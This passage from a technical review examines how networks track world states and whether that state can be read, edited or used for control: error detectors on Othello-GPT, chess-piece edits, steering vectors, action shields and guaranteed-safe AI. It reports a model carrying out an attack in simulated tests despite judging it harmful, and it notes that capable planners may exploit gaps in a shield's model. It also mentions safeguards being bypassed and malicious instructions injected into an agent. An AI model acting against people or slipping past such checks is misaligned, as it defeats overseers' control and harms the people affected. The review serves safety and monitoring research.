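Inserted errors may also be easier to detect than the network's own. If someone inserts an illegal move, the network may have encoded the board correctly, so the move conflicts with that encoding. But the network may output an illegal move because it has encoded the board incorrectly, and the move would then be legal on the board as encoded.

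### What an AUROC of 0.75 means when errors are rare

When Othello-GPT generated 1,000 games, 115 contained an illegal move. The step-length detector can score 50 moves in each game, so suppose that 115 of 50,000 moves are illegal. With an AUROC of 0.75, the detector rates an illegal move as more suspicious than 75% of legal moves on average, which leaves about 12,500 legal moves rated more suspicious than the illegal one.

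The number of false alarms depends on the threshold. At the threshold chosen in *From States to Dynamics*, the plain step-length signal flagged 66% of illegal moves and 32% of legal ones. In 50,000 moves, that would mean about 76 correct alarms and 15,800 false ones. The next table gives estimates for other thresholds, assuming the scores of legal and illegal moves follow bell curves of equal width.

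| AUROC | False alarms when catching half of the illegal moves | False alarms when catching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (step length) | 12,700 | 36,500 |
| 0.75 (with the gated autoencoder) | 8,500 | 31,300 |
| 0.94 (supervised probe) | 700 | 9,000 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 that catches half of the illegal moves raises about 150 false alarms for each correct one. Even the supervised probe raises about 12. These estimates assume that the detectors work as well on the network's own errors as on inserted ones.

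The network's own probabilities would be a natural comparison. Othello-GPT should give all legal moves about the same probability, so if it picks a move with a much lower probability than the others, that already suggests the move may be illegal.

### The need to know what to look for

Propositional probes require someone to list the categories and their possible values. Counterfactual simulation requires a description of at least one step towards the answer. Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge can be enough, since their method worked on multiple-choice questions about many subjects using only the questions' shared format. But its results were least impressive on those questions.

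A written action model specifies the relevant variables, but anyone who has that model and the full trace can check the network's answer without looking at activations. Detecting errors from activations would be most useful where nobody has such a model, but the right variables are hardest to find in those cases.

Most of the tests on text also leave out state changes. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) notes that its trials contain no state changes or results of actions, and neither do the passages used for the propositional probes. With three people instead of two, the similarity score of Feng and colleagues no longer clearly separated the second person from the third. Passages with state changes may be even harder, since Tang and colleagues could not reliably decode the full contents of the boxes at the end of the question.

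In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) decoded changing states from Qwen2.5-7B's representations of stories in which four people carry three objects between six rooms. A linear probe on the activation at the end of each sentence identified the objects' locations with only 42.0% accuracy. A more elaborate decoder estimated where each person was and who held each object, then applied the rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. Its accuracy was 98.1%, or 97.3% when it used only the story so far.

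Much of the tracking in this experiment happened in the decoder. A similar decoder that read each sentence separately, carrying nothing forward, located people with only 51% accuracy. This suggests that the decoder mainly read what had just happened from the activations and worked out the state itself. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps a state, but it could be useful for monitoring, because a decoder with its own record might detect when the model clearly encodes an outdated value.

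Probes may also fail on the unfamiliar sequences for which they are most needed. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated several published analyses using fixed word vectors, which don't vary with context, instead of a model's activations. The word vectors passed controls that the original studies had used to rule out simple word associations. A probe that relies on such associations will tend to predict the usual state. For example, it might output "open" whenever a story mentions someone walking through a door, even in a story where the door was shut.

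### Three routes to a prediction

| | Structure of the task | Known circuit | Activations on one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people need | a formal description of the task and the architecture | a mechanism they have traced in the network | access to activations and usually labelled examples |
| When they can predict | before training | before running the input | after the network has processed the input |
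| What they can predict | whether a type of sequence will cause failures at some length | which wrong answer a situation tends to produce | whether one answer is probably wrong |
| What they can miss | where the errors begin, and which answers are wrong | errors with other causes, and how often this one occurs | states that are clear but wrong |

These routes work better together, because knowing where errors are common makes a weak detector more useful. CodeLlama left out the second pill in 56% of the passages that Tang and colleagues wrote to test for this fault. Suppose a detector for such passages had an AUROC of 0.75 and was set to catch half of the errors. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would raise 28 correct alarms and only seven or eight false ones per 100 passages. But it would need that AUROC on these passages alone, and a detector whose score came from recognising difficult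 types of passage would do worse.

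## What does a represented state let people control?

People can influence a network that tracks a changing world by correcting the state it has encoded or by blocking some of the actions it proposes. Corrections work well in some small game networks and unevenly in language models. Blocking doesn't require access to the network's activations, but it depends on a good action model. With either method, the network still chooses among the available actions.

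### What a clean edit requires

Suppose a network encodes the door as open when it is shut, and an operator wants to correct this. The operator has to change the variable that the network uses, which may not be the one a probe reads most easily. In the boxes task, probes could read a removal in two places, but the model used only one of them. The edit also has to reach every copy of the fact that later layers will read, and it should not change anything else, such as the person's location.

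The last two requirements conflict. Editing more layers makes it more likely that every copy changes, but it also disturbs more of the network. Chawla and colleagues applied their Othello edits to all eight layers at once and note that this may be more than necessary.

### Deleting a chess piece

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested edits on a 12-layer transformer they had trained on 94 million online chess games. The network's moves are legal 99.9% of the time. They trained linear probes to read the piece on each square, then used the probes' directions to delete the piece on the square the network ranked highest, which normally made its top-ranked move illegal. They then measured how much probability the network gave to moves that were legal on the edited board.

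| Edit | Probability on legal moves |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Direction from a linear probe | 88.8% |
| Direction from a sparse autoencoder | about 41% |

On an unedited board the figure is 99.7%, so the linear edit closed about four fifths of the gap. The paper calls the 88% a success rate, but it is an average probability, not the share of edits that worked. Editing with the sparse autoencoders was hardly better than not editing. A random vector of the same length as the linear edit left the network's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the edit's effect depended on its direction.

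This measure can't show that the network updated the whole board, because an edit that only stopped the network from choosing the deleted piece's square would also score well. One worked example is better evidence. After White's pawn moved to e4 and Black's to d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing Black's pawn. The researchers then edited only Black's pawns, putting one back on d7 and moving another to e5, which left the pawn on e4 with no legal move. The network then gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2.

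The strength of the edit also matters, since weak edits had little effect and very strong ones made the network output nonsense. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025) found that the strength should fall exponentially as the input gets longer. An edit strength that works on short games may therefore be too high for long ones, where errors in the state are more likely.

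### States that a probe can read but not change

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same type of network on four versions of Othello and compared how well they could read and edit the board. They scored each edit with

edit index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Here d_new is the distance from the network's output to the correct output for the edited board, and d_old is the distance to the correct output for the original board. The index is +1 for a perfect edit and −1 if nothing changes. It covers only the moves whose legality should change. A separate fidelity score covers the whole output, so it also detects unwanted changes to other moves. The fidelity score is 1 for a perfect result and 0 if the output is no better than without the edit.

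| Rules | Probe score (1 is perfect) | Edit index | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | 0.70 |
| Discs go next to one's own, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | 0.17 |
| Discs go next to one's own, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | 0.00 |

The board in the last version was the easiest to read with a probe but the hardest to edit. In that version, a disc on a given square has the same colour in every game. A probe can therefore infer the colours from which squares are occupied, and the network doesn't need to represent colour separately. Editing the colour that the probe reads has no effect because the network doesn't use it.

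In ordinary Othello, a linear edit at a single layer worked about as well as a method that repeated its edits through the later layers (+0.82 against +0.83). The single-layer edit had to be made near the middle of the network, which seems to be where the game is compressed into a representation of the board. Earlier Othello experiments got their best results by editing several layers, so choosing the right layer may reduce the number of edits needed.

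Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks to predict a row of pixels that shows two moving discs. When they edited a disc's position, the linear probe read out exactly the new position, but the disc did not move in the predicted picture. They then trained a map in the opposite direction, from the discs' true state to the activations, and overwrote the activations with its output, which gave an edit index of +0.59. They hypothesize that the network shifts the recent pictures and refines the result without ever computing the discs' positions, and that the map succeeds by writing a rough version of the next picture.

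Training can make a state easier to edit. When the viewpoint changed with every picture, the network had to form a state before receiving the next viewpoint. In a version with eight pixels, changing the viewpoint this way raised the index for linear edits from +0.21 to +0.55. These tests cover only the next output, and making an edit last longer required rewriting the history as well.

### Steering language models

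In language models, researchers usually edit broad traits instead of single facts. They average the model's activations over examples with a trait, such as concision, and subtract the average over examples without it. They then add the result, called a *steering vector*, to the model's activations as it writes.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to steer 67 behaviours in three open models. Between 47 and 52 responded reliably, depending on the model. Steering one behaviour also changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Some pairs of behaviours affected each other in opposite ways. In one model, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness.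 Using only activations from unsteered text, the researchers correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged.

Researchers can also partly predict whether a steering vector will work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured the ratio of the distance between the two groups of activations to the spread within each group. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes most of the unreliability to examples whose differences point in inconsistent directions.

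Steering that works in one setting often doesn't work in another. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models acknowledge the hints that had influenced their answers, but this worked reliably only in the largest of three models, and mainly on one dataset. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) found that results varied more between steering vectors than between prompts. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) recommends judging steering under the conditions in which people will use it, not on clean test prompts.

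Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid probes because a probe's direction may not match the one the model uses. They adjust the activations until the model's own probabilities favor the intended output, and report more reliable edits on two grammar benchmarks. But when the goal is to correct a state, an edit that produces the right next word may leave the wrong fact in place, and the error could return in a later sentence.

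Most of this is indirect evidence about state tracking. Correcting how a model represents one door might have fewer side effects than changing its style, but the correction also has to apply to the right door. The repairs to the "gone" mark in the boxes task are closer to what an operator would need.

### Checking an action before it happens

The second way to control a network requires a separate program that holds an action model and the current state. Suppose the study is badly ventilated, so nobody may be inside with the door shut. The program then handles each action as follows:

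1. The network proposes an action a.
2. The program checks that every precondition of a holds in the current state s.
3. It computes the next state, s′, with the STRIPS rule.
4. It checks s′ against the safety rule.
5. If both checks succeed, it carries out a and stores s′ as the current state. Otherwise it blocks a and can tell the network why.

If the current state is {open, study}, the results are:

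| Proposed action | Preconditions | Next state | Safety rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-door | not met | | | block |
| close-door | met | {shut, study} | broken | block |
| leave | met | {open, hall} | kept | allow |

People can write the action model themselves or use one extracted from a network, such as the STRIPS models described earlier. An external register like Lee's could store the state. But if the stored state is wrong, for example because someone else closed the door, the program may allow a dangerous action.

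### Shields that look ahead

Checking only the next state isn't always enough. Suppose the wind can blow the door shut. Entering the study leads to {open, study}, which the rule permits, but the wind might then shut the door before the person can leave.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to keep systems that learn by trial and error from causing accidents while they learn. It uses a *shield*, a program computed in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The paper gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it gets there.

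The computation treats the environment as an opponent. It starts with a list of the forbidden states and adds every state from which the environment could force the system into a listed one, whatever the system does. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. In the door world, the list starts with {shut, study}, and the computation adds {open, study} because the wind could shut the door. If the person is in the hall, the wind can only shut the door while the study is empty, so the list is complete. The shield therefore never lets the person enter the study.

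A shield can give the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the network chooses it. In both cases it interferes only when an action could lead to a violation, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works inside. It can enforce only rules of the form "this must never happen", so it can't ensure that the network ever reaches its goal.

The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real environment might do. If the designer forgets the wind, the shield lets the person walk into danger. The shield also keeps everyone out of the study needlessly if the model includes a wind that never blows.

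### Checked plans and guarded agents

In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a similar division of labour for planning, called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a whole plan, and separate programs check it against explicit models. If they find errors, they send the language model a description of them, and it tries again. Any plan that passes is correct according to the checkers' models, however unreliable the language model is. A weak language model may need more attempts or never produce a plan that passes. Since all the checking happens before anyone acts, a bad proposal wastes only computing time.

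Language models now also act through software tools, for example by sending messages or changing files. These actions don't come with a list of preconditions and effects, so the rules have to be supplied separately. In *MetaAct* (2026), the language model supplies them, but only by filling in a form that offers six types of rule. One type fixes the order of two kinds of action, and another forbids repeating an action that changed nothing. A fixed program then turns the completed form into code that enforces the rule, but the model can still choose a bad rule.

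*MENTOR* (2026) compares guards of this type by features such as whether they block actions according to fixed rules or another language model's judgement. Another feature is whether they only forbid actions or also keep track of duties and stop the agent from ending its task while one is outstanding.

Blocking actions can also trap a system in a state that breaks the rule. Suppose nobody may be in the study, but the person is already there with the door shut. Opening the door leaves them in the study, so a check on the next state blocks that action and they can't leave. *SiLR* (2026) describes how guards that only allow or block each action can prevent a system from recovering when recovery takes several steps.

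*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment with a language model in which no run with the shield reached the prohibited state, even when the experimenters inserted malicious instructions. The shield added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. It also made some runs that would not have broken the rules without it less successful.

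### Guarantees from an explicit world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that highly capable AI systems need safety guarantees of a similar kind. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

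Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Relying on tests also means assuming that the inputs a system meets in use will be similar to those in the tests. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

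The world model is necessary because the same output can be safe in one situation and harmful in another. For example, closing the door is harmless if the study is empty, but may not be otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics rank near the top. On this scale, a game network used as a simulator would rank low, and a short list of extracted actions that an expert had checked would rank considerably higher.

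An obvious objection is that the real world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%, but an ε of one in a thousand gives only 37%. Guarantees over many steps therefore need extremely accurate models. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which a proof inside the model can't do.

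Their second reply is that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a system might act reliably without containing a model that people can read or verify. Othello-GPT nearly always makes legal moves, yet nobody has extracted a complete and compact set of rules from it. A system with a poor model of the world could also do a lot of harm.

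The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it is less convincing as a defence of guarantees, because an approach that promises only to reduce risk can tolerate more errors in its assumptions than a guarantee can.

Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. As with including the wind in the door world, the more behaviours the set contains, the fewer actions a verifier can prove safe.

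Writing the specification can be as hard as building the model. Engineers already write precise rules for avoiding collisions or keeping a drone within a safe region, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition of harmful advice. For now, the case for guarantees is much stronger for systems with a narrow task than for general assistants.

Even with an accurate model, a system can fail because errors also enter through observations, memory, the evaluation of plans and the execution of actions (Yu, 2026, *Towards Safe World Models*). *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a symbolic version of it as they go, so that a verifier can detect and measure deviations from a specification. This research programme has not yet produced a working system for open-ended settings.

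### Knowing what actions do and choosing among them

An action model describes what each action would do but not which action a network will take. Two networks could encode the door world equally well and predict every effect correctly, while one always moves the person into the study and the other always keeps them in the hall. State probes would give the same readings in both networks.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games doesn't favor some legal moves over others, so the board determines its entire output. This is partly why editing its board representation has such predictable effects. In a network trained on games between strong players, the same edit would change which moves the network treats as legal, but predicting its move would also require knowing what it had learned about good play.

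The same gap appears in much more capable systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that in simulated reruns of a security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 often carried out an attack even though, when asked separately, it answered that the attack would harm real people.

A shield works whatever the network's goal is, as long as the shield's model is right. But a network that is good at finding ways to reach its goal will also tend to find any gaps in that model. If the study has a window that the model leaves out, blocking the door won't keep the person outside. Planners found such gaps in some of the extracted STRIPS models. A shield that has worked well with random or careless proposals may therefore be less reliable with proposals from a capable planner.

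### Controllability in control theory

Control theory, the mathematics of directing systems that change over time, has a narrower definition of controllability than the one used so far. A system is controllable if, from any state, some sequence of inputs can take it to any other state in a finite time. The door world is controllable with its four actions, but it wouldn't be without close-door, because nobody could shut the door once it was open.

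Conant and Ashby interpreted their 1970 theorem as showing that the simplest system able to regulate some part of the world must be a model of that part. Li and colleagues consider the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in real settings, so it doesn't guarantee that a network which acts well contains a state people could find.

In 2023 Bhargava and colleagues applied the control-theory definition to prompting. They treated a language model as the system and the added prompt tokens as the inputs, then asked which outputs a short prompt could produce. For more than 97% of the Wikipedia passages tested, a prompt of at most ten tokens could make the model produce the correct next token. Short prompts could sometimes make the least likely next token the most likely. They also proved that an attention layer's weights limit how far a prompt can move the layer's output.

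A model that is highly controllable in this sense isn't necessarily safe. The result shows that a suitable prompt exists, but someone still has to find it, and the result covers only the next token, not a long series of actions. Anyone who can write a prompt could also use this control, including people with bad intentions. To make a system safe, an operator usually needs to ensure that no input can lead to certain outcomes, which is what a shield does for the states in its model.
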